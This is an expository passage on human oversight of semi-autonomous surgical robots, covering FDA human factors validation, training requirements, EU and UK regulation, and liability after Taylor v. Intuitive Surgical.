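Supporters of supervised autonomy argue that the surgeon's veto keeps it safe. Krieger told Medical Design Briefs that "the surgeon remains in control", because the robot announces its next action and the surgeon can confirm or redirect it. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all participants expected the surgeon to be physically present even if the robot did the operating, and to intervene if necessary.

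Announcements should help, because the surgeon then knows what to look for before anything moves. If the robot waits for an answer, the surgeon has time to object before it acts. If it starts moving while the surgeon is still speaking, a pedal would be a better control than a voice command, because a five-word objection such as "No, clip the duct first" takes two seconds at a normal speaking rate of 150 words per minute.

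An announcement also can't reveal every mistake. If the software has confused the duct with the artery, it announces a sensible plan to clip the artery, and the surgeon has to see from the picture that the clip is heading for the duct.

The rabbit experiment gives the veto's supporters some evidence that human decisions matter. On the live rabbits, the software's own method of recognising the phase of the operation agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. In simulation, letting software trained on video of the demonstrations choose the phase cut the success rate from 81% to 25%. The surgeon's keypresses were therefore essential. But they were planned decisions made before each phase, so they are little evidence of whether a surgeon can catch a sudden error.

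When something went wrong in the fourth rabbit, a software limit stopped the arm. The team had also limited how far an instrument could stray from its port, and that day the instruments exceeded this limit only while a person was steering them remotely. Returning control to a human can introduce new errors, particularly if the person has to take over in a hurry.

### The case against nominal supervision

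Critics worry that the surgeon could become a supervisor in name only, blamed for harm they had no power to prevent. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, warns that responsibility becomes ambiguous if an AI-driven system harms a patient, because the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer and the programmer could each be accountable. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* says that AI may dilute the surgeon's authority and cause confusion about who is in charge, but that the surgeon, or sometimes the anaesthetist, is still ultimately responsible for the patient's safety.

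The short time available gives reason to doubt that a surgeon can take over during fast movements and irreversible steps. No surgeon can reliably stop an arm that will reach the bowel in 0.6 seconds. Experiments on attention support the same doubt, but less directly, since the strongest come from driving and flying.

The objection is much weaker for a slow-moving camera with plenty of room around it. An attentive surgeon has several seconds to react, and stopping the arm usually does no harm. The surgeon also decides whether to switch on automatic following, and one who uses it in a cramped space, against the instructions, bears some responsibility even if the final error happened too quickly to stop.

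Answering the question for each function would therefore be more useful than answering it for surgical robots in general. The maker could measure how long representative surgeons take to notice and stop realistic failures, then set the speed limit so that nearly all of them succeed with time to spare. After an accident, synchronised video and event logs could show when the error became visible, when the surgeon acted and when the machine stopped. This would help distinguish a surgeon who had four seconds to act but was looking at a phone from one who had only half a second.

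The declaration that *The robotic PIANO* proposes for each automated function would also name an "accountable supervisor", so everyone would know in advance who is supposed to be watching. Naming someone would be fair to them only if the maker had shown that a supervisor has time to intervene.

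## How human factors tests check that a system can be used safely

A maker can test whether surgeons notice and stop a malfunctioning camera by watching them use one. Such tests are part of human factors engineering, which fits machines to the abilities and limits of their users. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes the process the agency recommends to makers.

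### From a list of tasks to a final test

The maker first breaks the use of the device into small tasks. For a robotic camera, these might include putting a sterile drape over the arm, choosing which instrument to follow and switching following off. For each task, the team asks what a user could do wrong or forget to do, and what harm might result. The team can work forward from the user's action to the harm, using failure mode and effects analysis, or back from the harm, using fault tree analysis. Both methods rely on the team's imagination, and the FDA notes that real use errors often surprise the people doing the analysis.

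A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm. The maker judges this by how bad the harm would be, not how likely it is, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a use error before watching people use the device.

Next, the maker tries to design the hazards out. If that is impossible, it adds protective measures such as interlocks and alerts. Warnings and training come last in the FDA's order of preference, because people forget what they learned and may not have the manual at hand. One of the agency's examples of safer design is to automate a function that people often get wrong. A robotic camera automates the camera assistant's job, but it also adds critical tasks, because the surgeon has to notice the software's mistakes.

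During development, makers run formative evaluations, which are small, often informal tests with mock-ups or prototypes. Participants may think aloud, and the company's own employees can take part. Problems found at this stage are cheaper to fix than those found later.

The human factors validation test comes last and uses the final design. Participants have to resemble real users and perform every critical task in realistic conditions, which can include dim light, alarms and interruptions. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user group. Surgeons and nurses would normally be separate groups because they do different things with the robot. Company employees should not take part, and the person running the test should not coach participants or ask them to think aloud.

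Participants should also get the same training as real users. Because people forget, the maker has to leave time between the training and the test. An hour's lunch break is sometimes enough, but the FDA suggests a day or more for some devices.

Observers record use errors and close calls, in which the user gets into difficulty but recovers before harm occurs. They then interview the participants to find out why these happened. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three people flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient, and two others do it correctly but find the screen confusing. The maker redesigns the screen and tests it again. Promising more training would not be enough unless the maker had data showing that the training worked.

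### One row of a use-related risk analysis

Makers record this reasoning in a use-related risk analysis, a table with a row for each user task. The example below shows one row, with the column headings listed down the side. The headings come from *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, which Fiala and Maiorana (2026) presented to makers on behalf of the FDA's human factors team. The entries are illustrative and do not come from Moon Surgical.

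| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task number | 14 |
| User task | Stop instrument following when the wrong tool is tracked |
| Possible use error | The surgeon does not notice, reacts too late or presses the wrong control |
| Hazardous situation | The camera turns away while an instrument is cutting |
| Potential harm | Bleeding, or injury to the bowel or bile duct |
| Severity of harm | Serious |
| Critical task | Yes |
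| Risk control measures | The screen marks the followed tool; the camera moves slowly; pushing the laparoscope switches following off; training covers this failure |
| Validation method | In a simulated operation, the software switches to the wrong tool without warning while the surgeon is busy |

The three use errors in this row have different remedies, so a careful maker would probably give each its own row. A clearer mark on the screen may help a surgeon who doesn't notice the problem, but it won't help one who presses the wrong pedal. A slower camera gives more time to a surgeon who reacts late.

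If the person running a human factors test tells the surgeon that the camera is tracking the wrong tool, the test can show whether the surgeon knows how to turn tracking off, but not whether the surgeon would have noticed the error without being told.

The maker also needs to set a time limit in advance. The FDA advises makers to time tasks only when speed matters clinically, as it does here. In the earlier example of a laparoscope moving towards the bowel, the surgeon had 1.5 seconds to stop it. Without a limit, a surgeon who took ten seconds would count as a success.

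### What makers send to the FDA

For years, makers were often unsure whether they had to include a validation test when they applied to sell a device. The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), issued on 29 May, is meant to settle this for 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval applications. It uses a flowchart with four decision points to sort each application into one of three categories. It is not legally binding, but the FDA began applying it on 1 August 2026.

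| Decision point | Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Does the application modify an existing device, or rely on human factors work for a similar device from the same maker? | Go to C | Go to B |
| B | Has the user interface, training or labelling changed, or the intended users, uses or environment? | Category 1 | Go to C |
| C | Does a new device have critical tasks, or does a change add or affect any? | Category 2 | Go to D |
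| D | Given the interface's history and complexity, and how well existing safeguards work, should the maker submit validation data? | Category 2 | Category 3 |

In Category 1, the maker sends only a conclusion and a short summary. In Category 2, it also describes the users, the interface and any known problems, and explains why it left out validation data. In Category 3, it sends a full report with the use-related risk analysis and the validation test results.

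A maker can therefore leave out validation data even for a device with critical tasks, if it makes a good enough case at point D. Fiala and Maiorana give the example of a new spring-loaded lancet for drawing a drop of blood. Using it involves critical tasks, but the design is simple and people have used similar lancets for years, so it falls into Category 2. Replacing the monochrome screen of an infusion pump's programmer with a touchscreen falls into Category 3, because the interface is complex and has a history of use errors.

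Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that Point D is the main change from the 2022 draft, which would have put any device that reached this point straight into Category 3. Lenz, who advises device makers, expects some disagreements over what counts as complex. The guidance includes devices that involve monitoring, and monitoring is much of the surgeon's job during instrument following. If a company added this mode to a camera holder, the device would therefore probably fall into Category 3. ScoPilot received its clearance before the final guidance applied.

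The FDA's example for Category 1 is less reassuring for AI. A company improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut, and it sends no new test data because nothing changes for the user. Suppose a company retrains a camera's detector, and the new version makes half as many errors overall but sometimes confuses two graspers that the old one could tell apart. The buttons and the screen are the same, but surgeons have to catch a mistake they have never seen before. If the company updated its training or instructions to warn them, it would answer yes at point B and have to consider the critical tasks. If it didn't notice the new error, the update could end up in Category 1.

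The category determines what the maker sends the FDA, but the maker still has to test the device. Fiala and Maiorana stress that makers must still manage the risks of use and should keep the records. According to Lenz, FDA reviewers usually expect to see the results of human factors studies, so a company that leaves them out should be ready to provide them on request.

### The revised general guidance and IEC 62366-1

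The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) replaced the 2016 version on 3 August. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, lists three main changes: the FDA updated the definitions, shortened the section on documentation and deleted the appendix with a report outline, since the May guidance now covers what to submit. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the revision as a clarification and reports that the core expectations for validation tests have not changed.

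The new definition of "abnormal use" could matter to surgeons. It covers a deliberate act that goes against normal use and that the maker could not reasonably do more to control through the interface. If a surgeon switches on instrument following in a cramped space despite a warning, the maker can call this abnormal use only after showing that no reasonable design change, such as a lower speed near tissue, would have reduced the risk.

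Many of the revised definitions come from IEC 62366-1, the international standard for making medical devices safe to use. The standard calls this work "usability engineering", which the FDA treats as equivalent to human factors engineering. The standard covers much the same process, from analysing how people will use the device to evaluating the finished interface. A maker can therefore do most of the work once for several markets, although the FDA normally wants validation test participants to live in the United States. Following the standard is good evidence of a sound process, but it doesn't show how often surgeons make a particular mistake.

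### The Hominis test

Hominis is a console robot for gynaecological operations such as removing the uterus. It reaches the organs through the vagina with two jointed arms. Its maker, Memic, tested it with 50 surgeons and 21 operating room staff, according to Innolitics' *Hominis Surgical System*, which reproduces the FDA's summary. Of these, 24 surgeons and 16 staff were from the United States, so both American groups met the FDA's minimum of 15. The surgeons' experience with robots ranged from none to ten years.

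Participants worked in a simulated operating room, in teams when the task required it. The critical tasks ranged from assembling and draping the robot to withdrawing its arms from the patient. They included pausing and resuming control, replacing an arm, pressing the emergency-off button and using a hand tool to straighten the arms so that the team could remove them.

Memic gave the participants a shortened training course to represent the worst case. Under the FDA's 2016 guidance, a test is invalid if participants' training differs from that of real users, but shortened training is a sensible exception, because people who manage with less training should also manage with more. However, the course concentrated on the critical tasks and sterile technique, so participants may have been better prepared for the test than the course's length suggests.

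Observers rated each attempt as successful, difficult, a close call or unsuccessful, with a separate rating for tasks that a participant skipped for unrelated reasons. In a close call, the participant completed the task but in a way that could have harmed a patient. Memic analysed the causes of difficulties and close calls but counted both as passes. A critical task passed if every participant eventually gave the correct response.

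All the critical tasks passed. Participants had difficulty in several cases, but Memic concluded that these difficulties would have caused no harm or would only have made the operation slightly longer, and it did not change the critical tasks. The summary does not give the number of close calls or of people who needed more than one attempt.

Passing users who eventually complete a task is reasonable for draping an arm, since the team can start again with a new drape. That standard is too lenient for the emergency-off button, because a surgeon who pressed the wrong button first would still pass, even if the arm could have injured the patient before the surgeon found the right one.

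### The Versius test

CMR Surgical has published a more detailed test of Versius, a console robot whose arms stand on separate carts. It recruited 17 teams, each with a lead surgeon, an assistant surgeon, a scrub nurse and a circulating nurse. The members of each team had never worked together, and 13 of the lead surgeons had some experience with robots. The teams took a three-and-a-half-day course like the one for customers, then worked through an operation on a cadaver while a trained observer watched each person.

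CMR Surgical had defined 288 critical tasks in advance. The teams performed 11,633 tasks, counting repetitions, and 7,501 of them were critical. They passed 98%, some with difficulty, and made 174 use errors. The company reported that no critical task had failed, but its rule counted a task as failed only if more than four people in the same user group got it wrong.

The errors are more informative than the pass rate. During a simulated console alarm, the teams had to push the carts aside and apply the brakes. Six people did not apply the brake, two of them because they thought a colleague had done it. A task that several people can do, such as braking a cart or pressing a camera holder's emergency stop, needs to be assigned to a named person.

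Some tasks were hard to stage, so the observers asked questions instead. One question was what happens to an instrument if its cart loses the connection to the console during surgery. Three of the 17 lead surgeons got this wrong and said that the training had not covered it. Another was what to be careful of when releasing a cart's brake, and 15 people failed to mention that thin cables could get trapped. Six of them were assistant surgeons, which is over the limit of four, though two of the six apparently knew the answer and left it out. CMR Surgical did not count this as a failed task, noting that it had not classed the mistake as critical in its risk analysis.

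The company then labelled the buttons on the console screen, improved the drapes and changed the course so that surgeons spent more time at the bedside and nurses more time at the console. The process worked as intended, because the test found weaknesses that the designers had missed and the company fixed most of them.

The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Versius Surgical System* summarises a separate validation study for the American market. Sixteen teams took part. Each team's surgeon received three days of training, and everyone else received two. The tasks covered hazards specific to separate carts, such as tripping over cables and collisions between arms. All the teams completed the tasks with "no pattern of use error or difficulties", but the summary gives no error counts.

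Hominis and Versius move their instruments only when the surgeon moves, so neither system's test examined whether a surgeon can supervise software that moves a camera by itself.

### What small samples can prove

Suppose that a fraction p of all surgeons would fail a task. If n surgeons take the test independently, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

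p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Users tested, with no failures | Highest compatible failure rate (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even if all 15 surgeons in a test complete a task, nearly one in five surgeons overall could therefore still fail it. With 50 surgeons, as in the Hominis test, the figure is about one in 17. That figure covers only surgeons who never get the task right, because the test counted late successes as passes. Team members can also correct each other, so their results are not fully independent and provide less evidence than the formula implies.

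A bigger problem with the Versius rule is that it doesn't support CMR Surgical's claim that allowing up to four errors per group gave 95% confidence that 90% of users could perform the critical tasks. Four errors among 17 people is a failure rate of 24%, and the true rate could be as high as 46%. Even if nobody made an error, the group would need at least 29 people to support the claim. The rule seems instead to test whether the failure rate is above 10%. If 10% of users would fail a task, five or more errors among 17 people would occur only about 2% of the time, so five errors are good evidence that the rate is above 10%, but four errors don't show that it is below 10%.

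According to the FDA, validation tests are meant to find design flaws, not to estimate error rates. In its 2016 guidance, the agency describes the tests as primarily qualitative and advises against judging them by numerical pass marks. If one surgeon presses the wrong pedal because two pedals look alike, the manufacturer can fix the problem without knowing whether 3% or 13% of surgeons would make the same mistake.

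The FDA bases its minimum of 15 participants partly on a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people tried out a piece of software. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. The agency acknowledges that the chance of finding a problem varies widely with the users and the device. If a flaw affects 20% of surgeons, a test with 15 of them has a 96% chance of revealing it. If it affects 2%, the chance is 26%.

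The reply is convincing for confusing buttons and unclear labels, which tend to cause many people to make mistakes. It is less convincing for takeover, where surgeons may occasionally fail to notice something even if the design has no obvious flaw. Claiming that surgeons can stop a camera in time means claiming that nearly all of them would succeed, which depends on how often they fail.

In its decision on a robot built into an operating table, the FDA lists human factors tests as one of eight measures against use errors, along with clinical testing, training and surveillance after the device goes on sale.

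### Studying rare failures and long-term use

Moon Surgical's public summary lists human factors and cadaver testing of ScoPilot but gives no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how many surgeons took part or whether the tests checked if they would notice the camera following the wrong tool.

Even full results would show little about how surgeons perform after months of reliable use. Participants in a validation test know they are being watched and can guess that something will go wrong during the session. A surgeon who has used instrument following for half a year without trouble does not expect a failure. In the flight simulator experiment described earlier, people missed more malfunctions when the automation's reliability was constant. A short test with several staged failures could therefore overestimate how well surgeons would take over in practice.

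Waiting for failures to happen naturally would take too long. If the camera made a dangerous error once in 200 operations, researchers would need about 6,000 operations to observe 30 errors. They could instead have surgeons perform simulated operations for several weeks with a camera that worked perfectly, then make it start following the wrong tool in one session. Each surgeon could provide only one good measurement, because anyone who had seen the first failure would be watching for the next.

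A comparison group would experience frequent failures from the start, as in an ordinary validation test. If 5% of this group missed the failure and 20% of the other group did, a study would need about 75 surgeons in each group, five times the FDA's minimum, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This would be expensive for one small company, but several makers could share the cost.

Researchers should also find out how quickly surgeons forget what to do. They could test one group the day after training, another after three months and a third after six. Each test needs different surgeons because taking it is a form of practice.

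The video and event logs that could help explain an accident would also be useful for studying routine operations. Reviewers would have to watch the video as well as count overrides, because an error the surgeon never noticed would leave no override in the log. The FDA accepts human factors testing in clinical studies but cautions that participants usually have different training and closer supervision than ordinary users. It also warns makers not to depend on users' own reports, which can be incomplete or wrong.

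The FDA required a postmarket study of Hominis. According to the requirement reproduced by Innolitics, the maker must examine how the training programme affects users' learning, behaviour and performance. The study could provide evidence about lasting habits that a one-day test can't.

Registries, which collect the results of routine operations, can reveal other problems. *A registry-based modified IDEAL stage 2b evaluation of urological procedures* followed the use of Versius in several British hospitals and reports a device failure in one operation. It also reports early trouble with robotic arms colliding, particularly when surgeons used four arms to remove a prostate. But a registry, like the patient studies of Maestro, would usually miss a brief tracking error that hurt nobody.

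## When training is a legal condition of use

A human factors validation test can show that people use a device safely after the maker's training, but not that a surgeon who skipped the training would. For some surgical robots, the FDA therefore includes training in the special controls, which are legal conditions for selling that type of device.

### The OTTAVA order

A recent example is OTTAVA, a Johnson & Johnson operating table with built-in robotic arms. On 21 July 2026 the FDA (2026) granted the company's De Novo request, which allows it to sell OTTAVA for keyhole operations in the upper abdomen. The order created a new device type under regulation 21 CFR 878.4966, with 16 special controls. These are the main ones on training:

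- The maker must develop a training programme specific to the device and update it when necessary.
- The maker may supply the device only to facilities that run the programme and ensure that users have completed it.
- A human factors assessment must show that users can operate the system correctly with the instructions and training materials provided, including when they need to reach the patient in an emergency.

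The programme must cover setting up, using and shutting down the robot, controlling its instruments accurately, handling faults and emergencies, and avoiding use errors. The order does not specify the number of hours or supervised operations, the pass mark, or when refresher training is due. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement with very different courses. A competitor that wants to sell a similar table will need 510(k) clearance and must meet the same controls.

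The supply rule binds the maker, because the FDA does not decide who may operate in a hospital. If a hospital lets untrained surgeons use the robot, the maker's remedy is to stop supplying that hospital. This threat is stronger when a robot needs new parts for every operation, as Hominis does with its single-use arms. But the maker would also lose a customer, and the order does not specify how it should check that users have completed the course.

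The labelling must describe the programme and state the limit on supply, so a hospital that buys the robot would find it hard to argue that it did not know about the condition.

### How the rule developed after Hominis

The FDA used almost the same wording for Hominis in February 2021. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, the training programme had several stages. Users had to meet preset criteria before operating on patients, and a proctor supervised their first cases. The maker supplied the programme to hospitals and planned to revise it using user evaluations, user feedback, complaints and service reports.

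All the surgeons in the 30-patient clinical study of Hominis had completed this training, so the clinical results, like those of the human factors test, apply to trained users. Three of the surgeons had never independently performed a robotic operation, yet the group completed all 30 operations without switching to another method.

In February 2024 the FDA set the same two conditions, a training programme and limited supply, for MIRA, a miniature robot that works inside the abdomen during bowel surgery. The order setting these conditions is on Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System* page.

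Dexter, a console robot for hernia repair, followed in October 2024. The FDA summary on Innolitics' *Dexter L6 System* page contains the same limit on supply. It adds that the company's training covers only the robot and "does not replace the necessary medical training and experience" for keyhole surgery. A surgeon could therefore complete the legally required course and still be unready to operate.

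The three surgeons in Dexter's clinical study had each performed between 38 and 46 operations with the robot before the study began. They repaired hernias in 50 patients and completed 49 of the operations without switching to another method. The legal condition on supply refers only to completing the training programme, so a newly trained surgeon may have much less practice and may not do as well.

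The requirements for Hominis, MIRA and OTTAVA differ more in the evidence that the FDA wanted than in the training itself.

| Robot | What human factors work must show | Study required after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Hominis, 2021 | The interfaces support safe use in an operating room | Yes, including the effect of training on users |
| MIRA, 2024 | The interfaces support safe use in all settings | Yes, on clinical performance in a wider range of patients |
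| OTTAVA, 2026 | Users can operate the system correctly with the instructions and training materials provided | No |

The maker of Hominis must include a detailed summary of its training study data in the labelling, where hospitals can read it. The study required for MIRA instead measures outcomes such as complications and switches to open surgery, and it must include patient groups that the earlier research largely missed.

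For OTTAVA, the FDA judged the pre-launch clinical data sufficient. The company must still report each year on complaints, adverse events and some changes to the training programme. These reports may reveal a serious problem, but they do not measure whether the training works. OTTAVA's human factors requirement partly makes up for this because it is more explicit about training than the one for Hominis.

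### Maestro and the general endoscope rule

In March 2025, the FDA cleared Maestro with ScoPilot, its instrument-following mode, under 21 CFR 876.1500. This general rule for endoscopes and their accessories also covers light sources, certain scissors and basins of disinfectant. An earlier version of Maestro came under the rule for powered operating tables. Neither the clearance letter for the ScoPilot version nor the accompanying summary makes user training a condition of sale.

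The Maestro page on Innolitics nevertheless lists OTTAVA's special controls, including those on training. This appears to be a database error. The FDA's order assigns these controls to a different regulation, and they refer to an "integrated operating table", which Maestro does not have. The order also came 16 months after Maestro's clearance.

Moon Surgical checked the instructions for ScoPilot as part of its testing, but the public summary does not reproduce them. The company could use those instructions or its sales contract to require training. Such a requirement could matter a great deal in court after an accident, but would not have the same legal force as a special control. A hospital should obtain the current instructions and check what training they require and whether that training covers instrument following as well as the basic arm.

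The legal condition therefore depends more on the device's regulatory category than on its autonomy. The FDA's order for OTTAVA makes training compulsory, although it does not describe any AI function. Maestro can move the camera by itself, but its clearance has no such condition. The difference is partly reasonable, because OTTAVA's instruments cut and burn tissue while Maestro's laparoscope mainly provides a view. But ordinary keyhole surgery does not teach surgeons to notice when software has started following the wrong instrument.

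### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took full effect in 2021, requires makers to reduce the risk of use error and to consider users' knowledge, experience and training. Makers must provide training where appropriate and state in the instructions any special training or qualifications users need. The regulation does not generally ban supplying surgical robots to hospitals without a training programme, so the training required depends largely on what each maker specifies.

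The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body has to assess the device. Most surgical robots and surgical guidance software need such an assessment.

Under Article 14, makers must design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 26 is the closest European counterpart to OTTAVA's training condition, but it binds the hospital directly, whereas the American rule works through the maker.

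Neither article applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. The Medical Device Regulation is one of those laws, so the rules will apply to surgical AI that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device or part of one from the 2028 date, a year later than originally planned.

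A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The exemption also covers organisations that use the model. Moon Surgical already had a European version of Maestro with automatic following in 2024, so hospitals might be able to use that version after August 2028 without the duty to assign trained overseers. It is less clear whether retraining the detector on new instruments would count as a significant change.

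Makers may also dispute whether a camera mode is a safety component. The Omnibus narrowed part of the definition, and its preamble excludes functions meant solely for user assistance or convenience from the term "safety function". Moon Surgical describes ScoPilot as an "ease-of-use feature", which seems to fit that exclusion. But a component also qualifies if its failure endangers people's health, and a camera that could press on the bowel after a tracking error probably meets that test.

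The Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit certain duties where device law already provides equal or better protection. These include the duty to design for human oversight, but not the hospital's duty to assign trained overseers, which is the part of the law most relevant to training.

The separate duty on AI literacy already applies, but it has been weakened. The original AI Act required makers and users of AI to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to take measures that support the development of that literacy. The European Union specified that they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy", citing the burden on organisations, particularly small companies.

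A hospital could probably meet this duty with a sensible general course on AI, which might explain automation bias well but not teach a surgeon which pedal stops the camera.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no national minimum training requirement for surgeons who use robots or AI guidance. RCS England recommends training, but its guidance is not law, and hospitals can set different standards. The EU's AI Act does not govern hospitals in Great Britain.

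In England, healthcare providers have a general duty to ensure that staff have the qualifications, competence, skills and experience to treat patients safely. This duty covers a surgeon using an AI-guided camera, but it does not specify how many supervised operations that surgeon needs. After an accident, a court might have to decide whether the hospital's own standard was good enough.

### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

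An American case shows what can happen when a hospital sets a low standard. In September 2008 Scott Bildsten, a urologist, removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot at Harrison Medical Center in Washington state. Bildsten had performed 80 to 100 open prostate removals but only two with the robot, both under a proctor, and this was his first without one.

The robot's maker, Intuitive Surgical, advised surgeons to begin with simple cases. Its guidelines called for patients with a body mass index below 30 and no previous surgery on the lower abdomen. Taylor's index was 39, and he had undergone three such operations. Intuitive also warned that operating was unsafe unless the patient was tilted steeply head-down, a position Bildsten did not use because of Taylor's weight.

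During the operation, Bildsten discovered a tear in Taylor's rectum and switched to open surgery. Taylor suffered respiratory and kidney failure, became incontinent and could no longer walk unaided. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death. Bildsten, his practice and the hospital settled, leaving Intuitive as the only defendant. The jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning Bildsten.

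The Washington Supreme Court threw out that verdict and ordered a new trial. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, Justice Owens (2017) wrote for the majority that the jury should have been told the maker had a separate duty to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, makers can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who is expected to pass on what the patient needs to know. The majority held that the doctrine did not apply to the hospital, because a surgeon has no comparable duty to pass on warnings to a hospital.

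The hospital, Harrison, needed the warnings to decide what to require of its surgeons. It approved surgeons to use the robot after two supervised operations, while two other hospitals in the state required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons did not become confident with the robot until they had performed 150 to 250 operations. If Harrison had known more about the risks, it might have asked for more supervision or barred surgeons from taking difficult patients as their first cases.

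The court also applied strict liability to the warnings, so Taylor's widow, who continued the case, did not have to prove that Intuitive had been careless. She still had to show that the warnings were inadequate and that this had caused the harm.

The ruling is about warnings, so it is only indirect evidence of how courts would treat poor training. Taylor's side argued at trial that Intuitive had a duty to train surgeons, but did not raise this on appeal, and the court did not decide it. Intuitive also still has a substantial defence, because a new jury could conclude that Bildsten's decision to disregard specific warnings was a superseding cause, one that cuts off the company's liability.

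Justice Madsen, dissenting, agreed that Intuitive had to warn the hospital but argued that a patient could not sue over a duty owed to someone else. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called the decision a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the duty under state law. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as an outlier that other states were unlikely to follow. The decision does not bind courts in those states.

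The majority still has a good practical argument that a hospital can't set sensible requirements if the maker tells only the surgeons what might go wrong. Special controls like OTTAVA's should reduce this problem, because the hospital has to run the training programme itself and will normally see the same safety information as the surgeons.

### Liability when training was inadequate

Courts have decided few cases about surgical AI. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2025 white paper from the surgical society SAGES, applies existing American law to the developer, the hospital and the surgeon. Developers can be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn about known limits. Hospitals are responsible for vetting the system, maintaining it and training staff. Surgeons must still provide the care that a reasonably competent colleague would.

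Suppose a camera starts following the wrong instrument, the surgeon doesn't notice, and the patient's bowel is injured. Liability could depend on why the training failed.

| What happened before the operation | Who would probably face the strongest claim |
|---|---|
| The maker knew that its software confused two graspers but left this out of the training and instructions | The maker |
| The maker explained the problem, but the hospital let the surgeon use the mode without taking the course | The hospital |
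| The surgeon took the course, then used the mode in a situation the maker had warned against | The surgeon |
| A software update introduced the problem, and the hospital did not pass on the maker's warning | The hospital |

More than one party can be at fault. In the Taylor trial, the jury could divide responsibility by percentage on the verdict form. Contracts can also shift the cost, for example if a hospital has agreed to cover the developer's losses. Hospitals should check for such clauses before buying, especially if the maker controls the content of the training.

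According to the white paper, courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a tool, and a surgeon can be negligent for following advice that a reasonably careful surgeon would have recognised as wrong. Under that standard, a surgeon who failed to stop the camera during an operation might look careless if 14 of 15 trained surgeons had stopped it in a realistic test. But the standard also offers some protection. If only five had stopped it, it would be harder to blame the surgeon and easier to question the design or the training.

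The SAGES paper proposes that surgeons obtain certification for specific AI tools. It argues that experience with an opaque system depends less on repetition than on training in its known failures and limits. Surgeons without the certificate would have to tell their patients. A surgeon who failed to disclose this could be liable for not obtaining informed consent if the patient was harmed, even if the operation met the usual standard of care.

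Making training a legal condition of use would give patients and courts a clear fact to check. The paper describes certification as an "objective, binary confirmation of competence", which is too optimistic. A certificate can prove that a surgeon passed a course, but it can't guarantee that the surgeon will notice a silent tracking error two years later. It could also become outdated if the maker retrains the software and the new version makes different mistakes.

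## What operators need to learn before treating patients

A surgeon who moves from ordinary keyhole surgery to a robot already knows the anatomy and the operation, but still has to learn how to set up the machine, control it and get it away from the patient in an emergency. If the robot uses AI, the surgeon also has to learn to supervise software. The best-studied courses do not cover this because they are for console robots, which move only when the surgeon does.

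### From online study to supervised operations

The Royal College of Surgeons of England divides robotic training into online study, device practice, simulation and hands-on training in real operations, where surgeons first watch or assist, then operate under a proctor, an experienced surgeon who supervises them. In December 2025 the college suggested these minimums for consultants (senior specialists) and surgeons on robotic fellowships (periods of advanced training).

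| Stage | What the surgeon does | Indicative minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Online study | Learns general principles, then the parts, uses and common faults of one robot | A certificate of completion, with an assessment |
| Device practice and simulation | Practises on a simulator, then on models, animal tissue or cadavers | 30 hours, with scores above 90% on every measure |
| Observation and bedside assistance | Learns to position the patient, place the ports, attach the robot, change instruments and remove the robot in an emergency | 10 to 15 operations as bedside assistant for a fellow, or two observed operations for an established consultant |
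| Supervised operations | Operates while a proctor watches and can take over | Ten operations, or five after a robotic fellowship |

The college warns that long-term evidence is still sparse and that the numbers are only indicative. They are based largely on the judgement of practising surgeons, and the college plans to revise them as better data appear.

The simulator minimum requires surgeons to reach a set score, however long that takes, and to complete a set number of hours even if they reach the score sooner. A surgeon who scores above 90% after ten hours would still have 20 to go. The score is probably the more useful requirement, although 90% on an easy simulator may show less skill than 80% on a hard one.

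Supervised operations are safe only if the proctor can take over. Some consoles enclose the surgeon's head, so RCS England recommends a second console for the proctor. Some specialties have few or no British proctors, but visiting surgeons from Europe or the United States can legally only give advice in the UK, not take over part of the operation. The college says this puts the patient, the surgeon and the hospital in "great jeopardy", and it wants the General Medical Council to offer such visitors temporary registration.

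### What the training studies found

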